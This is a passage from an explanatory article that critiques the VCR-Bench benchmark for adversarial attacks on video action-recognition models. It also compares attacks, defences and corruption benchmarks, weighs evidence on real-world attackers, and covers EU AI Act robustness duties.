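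Stronger noise would increase the radius, but it would also make the action harder for the model to recognise. Joshi and colleagues report that adding noise often caused catastrophic losses of accuracy on video, even though they had trained the model on noisy clips. They also report that high-confidence guarantees often required an unmanageable amount of memory.

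## VCR-Bench: one protocol for many models

Fooling rates from two laboratories are easier to compare if both use the same frames, budgets and counting rules. Plinskiy and colleagues at Lomonosov Moscow State University present such a shared test, VCR-Bench, in a paper for the ACM Multimedia conference in November 2026. The open-source program puts every model, attack and defence through the same steps. To the researchers' knowledge, it is the first video benchmark to cover clean accuracy, attacks and defences under one protocol.

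### What the program fixes and what the paper tests

VCR-Bench picks the same frames from a given video every time. It saves each video's result with the settings that produced it, including the test set, random seed, clip sampling and perturbation budget. It can also export the original, attacked and defended videos for viewing. Records like these would have answered several questions about Wei and colleagues' tables, such as how many Kinetics videos they actually used.

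Each model keeps its own resizing, cropping and released weights, which developers trained in different ways. VCR-Bench therefore compares finished models, which is useful for choosing one to install but makes it hard to tell which part of a design helped.

The program contains a good deal more than the paper gives separate results for:

| | In the program | With separate results |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 30 | 19 |
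| Attacks | 14 | 7 |
| Defences | 10 | 6 |

C3D and SlowFast are in the program but not in the results, so the results can't show whether C3D is unusually hard to fool. The results also omit VideoPure and the two attacks that Plinskiy and colleagues class as specific to video, StyleFool and BMTC.

Three of the seven reported attacks are closely related. I-FGSM repeats the basic gradient attack in small steps, MI-FGSM adds momentum, and AMI-FGSM is a further variant. Three more come from research on fooling software that rates image quality. One is named after Korhonen. The other two, named after Zhang, keep the change hard to see by using a perceptual measure, either LPIPS or DISTS, which compares structure and texture. The seventh, ST-Adv, shifts pixels slightly instead of recolouring them.

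The tests use 100 randomly chosen videos from Kinetics-400. Since the dataset has 400 action labels, at least 300 actions don't appear in the sample. White-box attacks may change each colour value by up to 8 levels and take up to 20 steps.

### Results for the models

The table shows results for seven of the 19 models, averaged over attacks, with each model's rank in brackets. A rank of 1 for fooling rate means that the attacks fooled that model least.

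| Model | Clean accuracy | Fooling rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAdaFormer | 80.0% (3rd) | 49.5% (1st) | 40.4% (1st) |
| TSM | 63.1% (16th) | 54.9% (2nd) | 28.5% (3rd) |
| TPN | 63.1% (15th) | 59.6% (4th) | 25.5% (10th) |
| VideoMAEv2 | 84.1% (2nd) | 66.0% (8th) | 28.6% (2nd) |
| TANet | 60.6% (18th) | 67.0% (11th) | 20.0% (17th) |
| UniFormerV2 | 86.7% (1st) | 68.9% (14th) | 27.0% (7th) |
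| R(2+1)D | 47.0% (19th) | 76.9% (19th) | 10.8% (19th) |

TAdaFormer ranks first and R(2+1)D last by either measure of robustness, but the order of the other models depends heavily on the measure. The attacks fooled TPN less often than UniFormerV2, yet UniFormerV2 has the higher robust accuracy because its accuracy before the attacks was about 87%, compared with about 63% for TPN.

Their gap in robust accuracy is 1.5 points, or one or two videos. The models in second to sixth place are within 0.63 points of one another, which is less than one video in 100. These differences are too small to justify choosing one of those five over another. TAdaFormer's lead of nearly 12 points is much harder to explain by the choice of videos.

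### Did every model face the same test?

Plinskiy and colleagues call the attacks "adaptive targeted attacks", which would normally mean that only one chosen wrong label counts as success, but their figures suggest that any wrong label counted. If only the chosen label counted, the usual formula, which calculates robust accuracy from the fooling rate, should give too high a result, because it would treat videos pushed to other wrong labels as correctly labelled. Yet it matches the published robust accuracy almost exactly in all 19 rows of the benchmark's results. The other possible explanation is that the program itself calculated robust accuracy from the fooling rate. If it did so with truly targeted attacks, real robust accuracy would be lower than the published figures.

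The clean accuracies are also odd. With the same 100 videos and frames each time, all 19 should be whole percentages, but none is. For six of the seven attacks, the robust accuracy and fooling rate together imply a clean accuracy of about 74%, averaged over models, but for the LPIPS version of the Zhang attack they imply about 54%. That attack was probably run on different videos, with different settings or on a different selection of models, which would partly explain the fractional percentages.

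The model results seem to come mostly from the same seven attacks, because averaging six results of 74% with one of 54% gives about 71%, which is also the mean clean accuracy of the 19 models. Query-based attacks are probably absent, since the protocol allows them 200 steps but no model averages more than 20.

ActionCLIP's average is exactly 20.00, the limit, while the other models' averages range from 10.96 to 18.86. An attack normally stops as soon as it succeeds, so this suggests that the attacks on ActionCLIP ran without early stopping. That doesn't necessarily change the fooling rate, but it affects the average distortion and running time, so ActionCLIP's figures for those two measures aren't comparable with the other models'.

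### Why TAdaFormer came first

TAdaFormer adjusts how it processes each frame based on the surrounding frames. Plinskiy and colleagues suggest that this makes it harder to manipulate. More generally, they suggest that robustness depends more on how a model combines evidence over time than on its size, its clean accuracy or whether it is a transformer.

The results support this only weakly. TANet is also built around a module that adapts to a video's timing, but the attacks fooled it on 67.0% of videos, more often than ten other models. TSN, which mostly ignores the order of frames, came third. Since both adaptive and very simple methods appear near the top, an explanation based on how a model combines frames could fit almost any ranking.

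The closest to a controlled comparison is TSM against a version of it with non-local blocks, which let each part of a frame draw on every part of the other frames. Their clean accuracies are almost equal (63.1% and 62.6%), but the fooling rate is 54.9% for ordinary TSM and 64.2% with the blocks. This could mean that mixing information more widely over time makes a model easier to fool. However, the comparison covers only one pair of trained networks, with about 63 correctly labelled videos each. A proper test would train the same network several times on the same data, changing only the part that combines frames.

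TAdaFormer may also have come first because the attacks stopped too soon. If every failed attack used all 20 steps, failures account for 0.505 × 20 = 10.1 steps of its 18.86-step average. The successful attacks then averaged about 17.7 steps, close to the limit, compared with 9.2 for UniFormerV2 and 10.4 for TSM by the same calculation. When successes cluster just below the limit, more attacks would probably succeed if given more steps. Carlini and colleagues gave a range of 100 to 1,000 steps for white-box attacks on images, so an obvious check would be to rerun the attack on TAdaFormer with 200. If its fooling rate rose to around 65%, the model would no longer appear unusually resistant.

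Plinskiy and colleagues add that successful attacks on TAdaFormer need more visible changes. The average squared change for TAdaFormer is the largest of any model, but it ranks only fourth worst on LPIPS. R(2+1)D, the easiest model to fool, has a worse LPIPS score. So larger distortion isn't a reliable sign that a model resisted the attack.

### What the average over attacks hides

Without any defence, the seven attacks gave very different results, averaged over models:

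| Attack | Fooling rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 93.0% | 5.2% |
| Zhang, LPIPS version | 93.0% | 3.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 89.5% | 7.8% |
| AMI-FGSM | 89.2% | 8.0% |
| Korhonen | 87.5% | 9.2% |
| Zhang, DISTS version | 12.6% | 65.0% |
| ST-Adv | 9.6% | 67.0% |

The average fooling rate is about 68%, although no individual attack's rate was close to that. Excluding the two attacks with the lowest rates would raise the average to 90% without any change to the models. The two Zhang attacks differ mainly in which perceptual measure they use, so the DISTS version's low rate seems more likely to reflect tight constraints or poor tuning than robust models.

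A model's average fooling rate doesn't show how often the strongest attack fools it. TAdaFormer's 49.5% would fit a rate of 66% under five attacks and 8% under the other two, which would make it more robust than the other models. It would also fit 93% under three attacks and 17% under the other four, and then an attacker who picked one of those three could fool it as easily as they could fool any other model.

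DEEPSEC, an older benchmark for image models, had the same problem. Carlini (2019) objected in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* that an average over attacks describes an attacker who chooses a method at random, which no real attacker would do. DEEPSEC had given one defence the highest average security score on CIFAR-10, although earlier attacks had shown that this defence was less accurate under attack than a rival under every measure of distortion.

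Carlini also found faulty versions of standard attacks in DEEPSEC. The benchmark reported a 30.4% success rate for a single-step gradient attack, but his own version reached 66% on the same model. Nothing suggests errors that large in VCR-Bench's gradient attacks, which fool the models about 90% of the time. But ST-Adv and the DISTS attack rarely worked, so it would be worth comparing them with the original code. Carlini also ran DEEPSEC's own single-step attack 16 times and found that its success rate varied with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. VCR-Bench's main results use a single random seed and give no margins of error.

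Averages do make sense if the tester knows how often attackers use each method. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) allows for this by weighting each attack by its frequency. A website could perhaps estimate the weights from records of past attacks, but attackers might switch methods once a defence blocked the old one. Averages also suit ordinary corruption, because nobody is choosing the worst type. *RobustBench* averages accuracy over types of noise and blur for this reason.

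A model's average performance under attack can be far better than its worst-case performance. Dai and colleagues tested 16 defended image models against nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. The defences had made progress on average, but in the worst case all 16 models did worse than random guessing.

### Counting a video as failed if any attack succeeds

AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks for image models, counts the worst result for each image. Two of the attacks follow the gradient with automatically chosen step sizes, but each tries to raise a different loss. One of these losses doesn't change when all of a network's raw scores are multiplied by a constant, which can make the gradients of other losses too small to follow. The third attack searches for the smallest change that flips the label, and the fourth needs no gradient.

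Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, give two reasons for using such different attacks. On some models one attack failed badly, but at least one of the others always worked. Two attacks with similar success rates may also succeed on different images. VCR-Bench's three FGSM variants seem less likely to make up for one another's failures, since a model that gives one of them no useful gradient would probably give none to the other two.

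Running every attack on every input is slow. *RoBIC* (2021) criticizes benchmarks that use 11 attacks per image for this reason, and prefers a few fast ones. AutoAttack saves time by running its attacks in sequence, each only on the images where the earlier ones failed. On an average VCR-Bench model, I-FGSM fails on only about 5 of the 74 correctly labelled videos. Running the other six attacks on just those videos would bring the total to at most 74 + 6 × 5 = 104 runs, compared with 518 if all seven attacks ran on every video.

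VCR-Bench may not need new runs, because it saves the result for each video. Anyone with those files can count how many videos survived every attack. Larger tests also look manageable. Based on the published processing times, running seven attacks on 100 videos for all 19 models would take about two days on one A100 graphics card. Ten times as many steps would take at most about three weeks.

Worst-case scoring would make VCR-Bench's scores much lower. Robust accuracy averages about 24% across attacks and models but only 5.2% under I-FGSM alone, and combining the attacks could only lower it further. Most of the models would then probably score between 0% and 10%. If a model still classified five of 100 videos correctly, the 95% Wilson interval would run from 2% to 11%, so the benchmark could hardly rank the models.

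This is a practical argument for averages, which at least spread the models out, but a smaller perturbation budget would do the same without giving credit for resisting a weak attack. *RobustBench* allows only 4 levels on ImageNet, and many of the models it ranks have had adversarial training. For the ordinary models in VCR-Bench, budgets of 1 or 2 levels might be more informative. *Evaluating the Evaluators* avoids having to choose a budget for image models by using curves that show the best result any attack achieved at each perturbation size. Its program keeps the best perturbation an attack found instead of the last one.

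Another way to account for attacks of unequal strength is to divide a model's accuracy under each attack by the best accuracy any model can achieve under that attack. Dai and colleagues multiply the result by 100 and call it the competitiveness ratio. They estimate the best accuracy by adversarial training. A model with 5% accuracy under a strong attack where 50% is possible gets a ratio of 10, and one with 67% under a weak attack where 70% is possible gets about 96. A tester can then report the lowest ratio as well as the average. For video, this would require first training strong models against each attack.

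*RobustBench* also excludes models that have zero gradients, behave randomly or solve an optimisation problem for each input, because no standard attack tests them reliably. VCR-Bench accepts randomised smoothing and temporal shuffling, a defence that can reorder frames at random. Covering more defences is useful, but the results for these need more checking. Two other features of *RobustBench* would help with this. AutoAttack warns when its result may be unreliable, and the ranking has a separate column for the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found, including with attacks from outside the project.

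### Simple defences

All six defences in the results alter the video before the model processes it. Four change each frame by cropping and resizing, flipping, blurring or rotating it. Shuffling reorders the frames, and the temporal median filter replaces each value with the middle one from neighbouring frames. The table gives robust accuracy averaged over models. The clean accuracies are estimates calculated from the published robust accuracies and fooling rates.

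| Defence | Clean accuracy, estimated | I-FGSM | Korhonen | ST-Adv | Mean of seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 5.2% | 9.2% | 67.0% | 23.7% |
| Crop and resize | 74% | 9.2% | 56.0% | 71.4% | 35.1% |
| Flip | 74% | 5.5% | 10.9% | 66.6% | 23.9% |
| Gaussian blur | 68% | 5.2% | 34.7% | 61.8% | 26.6% |
| Rotate | 69% | 14.0% | 58.0% | 63.5% | 36.2% |
| Shuffle | 74% | 5.3% | 24.9% | 67.2% | 26.8% |
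| Temporal median | 70% | 3.8% | 8.7% | 61.8% | 21.1% |

Rotation has the best average, but most of its gain comes from the Korhonen attack. Under I-FGSM, rotation raises robust accuracy from 5.2% to 14.0%, but the fooling rate is still 79.4%. It also seems to lower clean accuracy by about five points, so against the two weakest attacks it does slightly worse than no defence.

Cropping and resizing protects less against I-FGSM, but it works better than having no defence under all seven attacks and doesn't appear to reduce accuracy on unaltered videos. The temporal median filter works worse than having no defence under all seven, and lowers robust accuracy under I-FGSM to 3.8%. Smoothing over time may remove details that the models need but leave any part of the perturbation that stays similar from frame to frame.

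The defence results may mix tests of adaptive attacks, which take account of the defence, with tests of attacks that don't. Plinskiy and colleagues say they used adaptive attacks where they could and marked the other cases, but the published defence results carry no such marks. The VCR-Bench test of shuffling against I-FGSM was probably adaptive, because shuffling gave almost no protection. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, shuffling protected well against a gradient attack that ignored it, but hardly at all against one that took it into account.

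The Korhonen results are harder to interpret. Rotation raises robust accuracy by nearly 49 points under that attack, compared with about 9 points under I-FGSM. The Korhonen attack may not have accounted for the defence, or it may produce a pattern that any small shift in position disrupts. In either case, rotation protects much less against an attacker who can use I-FGSM instead.

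## Does deployment need tests against attackers?

All of these tests assume that someone is willing to compute changes to a video to fool a model. A buyer might reasonably doubt that such people exist, or think that fog, darkness and cheap cameras are a bigger danger. How seriously to take these doubts depends on the system, particularly on whether anyone near it would gain from a wrong label.

### The case for testing

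Some people clearly do gain from fooling a video recognition model. Plinskiy and colleagues mention attackers who want to get a video past content moderation, change the action that a surveillance system recognises, or suppress a safety-critical label while the video still looks normal to a viewer. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes how people who illegally stream pay-per-view events already crop the picture or film a television screen so that copyright software won't recognise the broadcast. In fall detection, the person who has fallen usually wants help, so an attacker would have to be somebody else, such as a person hiding an assault.

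Ordinary test data can't show how a model performs against an attacker, because attackers don't choose inputs at random. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, argues this in a short dissent included in it. He says it matters for security whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. The simplest gradient attack produces one altered version of each input, a tiny fraction of what an attacker could submit, but most undefended models will very probably get that version wrong.

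Testing against attacks can also suggest design changes that accuracy on clean video does not. If an attack needs thousands of queries, limiting similar uploads helps, but if it carries over from a public backbone, the developer should look at the backbone instead. If an adversarial pattern works only when it starts on the right frame, changing where clips begin may help.

### Attackers have simpler means

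Gilmer and colleagues' main objection is that research on defences has mostly studied a game that no real attacker plays. In well over fifty papers, the attacker receives a random input, may change it only slightly, and wins if the model gets it wrong. Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they have to preserve, and look for a real example of each kind:

| What the attacker must do | Example |
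|---|---|
| Make a change nobody could detect | No compelling example found |
| Keep the content of a given input | Streaming a boxing match illegally |
| Avoid looking suspicious | Walking past guards and a face-recognition camera |
| Include some particular content | Posting any objectionable video on social media |
| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone with a fake face |

Stealth can still help an attacker deny the attack or use it for longer. But an attacker who fails with an invisible change can try a visible one, such as a border around the picture, which viewers of an illegal boxing stream won't mind.

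An attacker may not need to fool the model. Papers often motivate their work with the example of a stop sign subtly altered to confuse self-driving cars. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over is easier, works in any light and from any angle, and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Self-driving cars have to handle missing signs anyway, because some blow down. Similarly, a burglar can cover a security camera's lens, and a shoplifter can stand with his back to the camera.

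This is a strong objection to treating a low fooling rate as proof of security. It's a weaker objection to the tests themselves. An attacker who may make any change can also make small ones, so if small changes fool a model, an attacker with the same access and more freedom can fool it at least as often. But a model that resists small changes may still be fooled by other kinds of change. Gilmer and colleagues tested what was then the best defence for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by altering only the background around each digit. The defended model resisted none of these attacks. Drawing a line across the digit at random also fooled it, after a median of six queries.

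A more realistic test for uploaded video would let the attacker crop, mirror or re-film it, add borders, or cover it with text, as long as people could still follow what was happening. Some of the query-based tests use text overlays and pasted rectangles, which makes them closer to this than tests with an 8-level limit.

### What real attackers have done

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched for evidence of real attacks in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company's working detector for phishing websites, which was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages in July 2022. The vast majority of these pages looked unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers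 found tricks that have been known for decades.

Neither search would easily find a successful adversarial attack. The database can only include failures that somebody noticed and reported, and a video that slips past moderation may never attract attention. The phishing pages were ones the detector had classified with low confidence, so they would not have included an attack that made it give a wrong answer with high confidence. In their slides, Apruzzese and colleagues answer "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

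Another problem is that the number of queries leaves out much of what an attack requires, including skilled people's time. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 competition in which contestants had to get phishing pages past a detector using as few queries as possible. The team that came first used 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the team that came third used 608 and was the first to submit. Both relied on their own expertise instead of an automated attack. Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences. Only three gave any cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

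They also stress that a model is usually only one part of a system. In Facebook's spam detection, the first layers are there partly to stop large-scale attacks, including those that rely on repeated queries, and few events reach the deep learning at the end. An attacker has to get past every layer. This supports testing the whole system, as the live-stream results also suggested, but it isn't a reason to leave the model out of the tests.

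*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) largely agrees with them about software that detects intrusions into computer networks. Outsiders can't see such a model's gradients, and the system isn't designed to answer their queries. Both points are less reassuring for video, because a website that accepts uploads answers a query every time it accepts or rejects a video, and many video models share public backbones whose gradients anyone can compute.

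An attacker may not need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) argues, in reply to Apruzzese and colleagues, that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best ones, which is much the same strategy as a gradient attack. Several of the query-based attacks on video already work roughly this way. So even if real attackers never compute a gradient, a gradient attack may still help testers quickly find weaknesses that attackers could find more slowly.

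### How often attacks happen

The effect of an attack on a system's overall performance depends on how many events it accompanies:

added misses = share of events attacked × rise in the miss rate

Suppose an attack raises a detector's miss rate from 5% to 90%, an increase of 85 percentage points. (All numbers in this example are invented.) If 1 in 10,000 falls involves an attack on the detector, attacks add 0.0001 × 85 = 0.0085 points to the overall miss rate, or less than one extra missed fall in 10,000. If 1 in 10 intrusions involves an attack, they add 8.5 points, or 850 extra missed intrusions in 10,000.

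Suppose that 40% of both kinds of event happen in poor light, and that poor light raises the miss rate for those events by 10 points. It then adds 4 points to the overall miss rate. For falls, that is about 470 times what attacks add, so money spent on better night footage would do far more good. For intrusions, attacks add more than twice as much as poor light does. Attacks and poor light add the same amount when attacks accompany about 4.7% of events.

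A fooling rate is only one of the two numbers in the formula, and it is often pessimistic because many tests give the attacker the model's parameters. The other, the share of events attacked, has to be estimated from knowledge of the site. That share can change quickly, because burglars who learn of a cheap method that works will use it more often. The average also treats all misses alike, although an intruder who prepares an attack on the cameras has probably chosen a valuable target.

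Goodfellow suggests similar reasoning for choosing between models. In an image example that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, one defended model beats an undefended one only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. The same calculation works for VFAT-WS, the fast adversarial training method, using clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack for 3D ResNet-18 on UCF-101. If a is the share of videos attacked, ordinary training (left) and VFAT-WS (right) are equally accurate overall when:

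51.1 × (1 − a) + 0.8 × a = 44.5 × (1 − a) + 31.3 × a

This gives a = 6.6 ÷ 37.1, or about 18%. For standard adversarial training, the figure is about 27%. Few camera systems are likely to face attacks that often, so on this evidence most owners would do better with the undefended network, unless an error under attack does much more harm than an ordinary one. On the Video Swin transformer, VFAT-WS slightly improved clean accuracy as well, so there was no such trade-off.

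Gilmer and colleagues treat lower clean accuracy as a security problem. An attacker can submit unaltered videos until the model gets one wrong, a method they call the test set attack. A defence that causes more ordinary errors makes this attack easier.

### Fog, noise and compression

Poor footage affects systems even when nobody attacks them, and researchers have built separate benchmarks for it. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions*, Yi, Yang and colleagues (2021) applied 12 corruptions at five levels of severity. Seven arise during recording (such as rain, fog and motion blur), and five during processing or transmission (such as compression and lost data). They used 200 of the Kinetics labels and 87 from Something-Something V2 (SSV2), a dataset in which the order of frames matters more. They trained the models on clean video and reported the average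 accuracy over all 60 combinations of corruption and severity. The columns headed "kept" show that average divided by accuracy on clean video.

| Model | Kinetics, clean / corrupted | Kept | SSV2, clean / corrupted | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSformer | 82.2% / 71.4% | 87% | 60.5% / 49.7% | 82% |
| 3D ResNet-50 | 73.0% / 59.2% | 81% | 57.4% / 46.6% | 81% |
| I3D | 70.5% / 57.7% | 82% | 58.5% / 47.8% | 82% |
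| SlowFast | 69.2% / 54.3% | 78% | 48.7% / 38.4% | 79% |
| X3D-M | 62.6% / 48.6% | 78% | 49.9% / 40.7% | 82% |

The averages combine corruptions with very different effects. Fog reduced TimeSformer's accuracy on Kinetics from 82.2% to 55.3%, while a changed frame rate reduced it only to 81.1%. On SSV2, changing the frame rate reduced the models' accuracy by 3.4 to 11.9 points, presumably because they relied more on movement there.

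Yi and colleagues conclude that transformers resist corruption better than convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the video, and that larger models resist it better than smaller ones. Their main results can't separate the effect of architecture from the effect of size, because the only transformer was also the largest model, with 121 million parameters against 46 million for the largest convolutional network.

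Schiappa, Biyani and colleagues (2023) tested six models more broadly in *A Large-scale Robustness Analysis of Video Action Recognition Models*, first released in 2022. They made 90 altered versions of the test videos from each of four datasets (UCF-101, HMDB-51, Kinetics-400 and SSV2), about 4.3 million videos in total. The alterations included noise, blur, compression, shuffled frames and camera movement. On Kinetics, the transformers MViT and TimeSformer kept 91% and 88% of their accuracy, while the four convolutional networks kept 78% to 80%. The difference was biggest under noise, where SlowFast kept only 53% of its accuracy and MViT kept 91%.

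On SSV2, however, X3D kept 76% of its accuracy and TimeSformer kept 77%, although X3D has only 3.8 million parameters. Schiappa and colleagues therefore dispute Yi and colleagues' claim that larger models are generally more robust. They also collected 4,708 real clips of UCF-101 actions in unusual conditions, such as odd lighting or a partly hidden person. MViT, a transformer, usually did better than ResNet-50 on these clips, but ResNet-50 did better when both were trained on artificially altered videos. A buyer can't assume, then, that a transformer will perform better on real footage.

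Both benchmarks are now history as far as the models are concerned, but newer tests find similar differences between corruptions. In *RobustFormer* (2024), the models tested on Kinetics-400 kept 89% to 96% of their accuracy under compression, but only 60% to 89% under motion blur. *GRAPE-Bench* (2026) asked 23 open models questions about the same videos before and after corruption. An obstructing layer of glass caused the largest drop in accuracy for every model, and poor focus caused the second largest for 22 of them. Among the driving videos, snow did the most damage on average. (The driving and everyday corruptions used different videos, so their drops aren't directly comparable.)

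Other recent benchmarks come closer to how cameras fail in practice. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Temporal Action Detection Models Against Temporal Corruptions* (2024) damages only some frames of a long video, as happens when a camera loses its connection for a second. Earlier benchmarks damaged every frame of a short clip. *AVROBUSTBENCH* (2025) tests models that use both sound and picture by corrupting the two together, as rain can when it blurs the picture and drowns out a voice.

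### Does resisting corruption predict resisting attack?

Corruption test results are unlikely to predict how well a model withstands attacks, so a buyer probably can't rely on the cheaper corruption tests alone. A corruption test measures average performance under changes chosen without reference to the model, while an attack looks for the worst change. In the toy model from the start, random noise of 50 levels in every colour value would typically shift the margin by only about 0.4, whereas an attacker can shift it by about 6 with a change of one level.

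Direct evidence on video is scarce because few studies test models against both attacks and corruption. Schiappa and colleagues left out attacks on purpose, and Plinskiy and colleagues report no tests of corruption. TimeSformer, the best model in Yi and colleagues' corruption tests, ranks ninth of 19 against attacks in VCR-Bench, by both fooling rate and robust accuracy. That fits the idea that the two kinds of robustness differ, but it's only one model, and the two comparisons used different trained weights and test videos.

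More researchers have studied the question with images, and they disagree. In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) trained some networks on attacked images (adversarial training) and others on images with common faults, such as blur, rotation and poor contrast. They concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that adversarial training can make networks much more vulnerable to corruption, especially fog and low contrast, but cites two earlier studies that found a benefit.

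*On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) offers a partial explanation for the disagreement. Earlier work had used publicly available defended models without adjusting the perturbation budget used in their training. The paper argues that adversarial training does help against corruption when the budget is suitable. However, in *Joint rotational invariance and adversarial training of a dual-stream Transformer* (2022), an adversarially trained image transformer did not show the strong resistance to corruption that the researchers had expected.

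Wang and colleagues report that, for video, VFAT-WS resists corruption better than single-step adversarial training and OUD. Those two are also defences, so the comparison doesn't show that adversarial training beats ordinary training. Their smaller experiment, which added noise with either fine or coarse patterns to the videos, is more informative. Adversarial training made the model more tolerant of fine noise. With coarse noise, two of their training methods, one of which included adversarial training, at first lost accuracy faster than ordinary training but then did better as the noise covered a wider range of patterns.

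Yi and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they trained a 3D ResNet-18 on videos with random noise. The table shows the model's accuracy on Kinetics, with noise strength given as the standard deviation.

| Training | Clean | Shot noise | Fog | Average, 12 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean video | 66.2% | 47.7% | 40.5% | 53.3% |
| Noise, strength 0.1 | 63.6% | 61.9% | 28.7% | 50.1% |
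| Noise, strength 0.2 | 57.8% | 60.7% | 14.0% | 43.8% |

Training on noise improved performance under noise and rain but reduced it under the other ten corruptions. On Kinetics, it fell most under fog and low contrast. No attacker was involved, but the pattern resembles the image results on fog and contrast. Making a model ignore fine detail may leave it more dependent on broad differences in brightness, which fog reduces. Because a model that resists one kind of change can be worse at handling another, deployments that face both fog and attackers need tests for each.

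### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also treats the two separately. Article 15 requires AI systems classed as high-risk to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their working life. Under one paragraph, they must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, which would seem to include fog and a failing connection. The next requires them to resist outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change how the system behaves. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including adversarial examples and tampering with training data.

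A good score on a corruption benchmark therefore wouldn't satisfy the second duty. But the measures have to suit the circumstances and the risks, so the provider of a fall detector could argue that attacks are too unlikely to justify an expensive defence. That argument would be much harder to make for a system that controls who enters a building.

The Act doesn't list action recognition as a category. Whether a video system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose:

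| Video system | Likely position under Article 15 |
|---|---|
| Identifying people at a distance by their faces | Covered, as a listed use |
| Safety component in managing road traffic | Covered, as a listed use |
| Monitoring and evaluating workers' behaviour | Covered, as a listed use |
| Fall detector sold as a medical device | Covered if the device needs an outside assessment |
| Inferring from gestures that a shopper intends to steal | Arguably covered, since the Act's definition of emotion recognition includes intentions |
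| Detecting crowds or abandoned objects, with no biometric data | Probably not covered |
| Driver assistance in a car | Not directly covered, since vehicle law applies instead |

The French cameras that search for crowd movements and abandoned objects may therefore fall outside Article 15, even though they are among the clearest examples of this technology in public use.

The duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved their start dates, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

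### Standards without a pass mark

Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy, maximum fooling rate or perturbation budget. It requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Providers must state in the instructions for use what level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity they have tested, so a buyer will at least be able to ask how they measured it.

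Harmonised standards are supposed to supply more detail. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting these standards, with separate work on robustness and cybersecurity. Delays in that work were one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing, in November 2025, to move the start dates.

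Existing international standards describe methods for assessing robustness. The first part of ISO/IEC 24029, a 2021 technical report, gives an overview of ways to assess the robustness of neural networks. The second part, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, which try to prove that a network's output stays within limits. Neither part sets a level of robustness that a video model has to reach. NIST AI 100-2, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks and defences and defines the terms for them. The 2025 edition is voluntary guidance and also sets no minimum level of robustness.

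A single pass mark, such as a maximum fooling rate of 20%, would be hard to defend. It means nothing without a perturbation budget, a query limit and a list of attacks, and a provider could meet it by choosing weak attacks. Providers can't rely on public benchmarks alone either. Plinskiy and colleagues say that VCR-Bench doesn't prove any particular classifier is secure, and that its results may not transfer to other kinds of video. For now, a provider has to decide which attackers are plausible, test against them, and justify to a regulator or customer why the remaining error rate is acceptable for that use.
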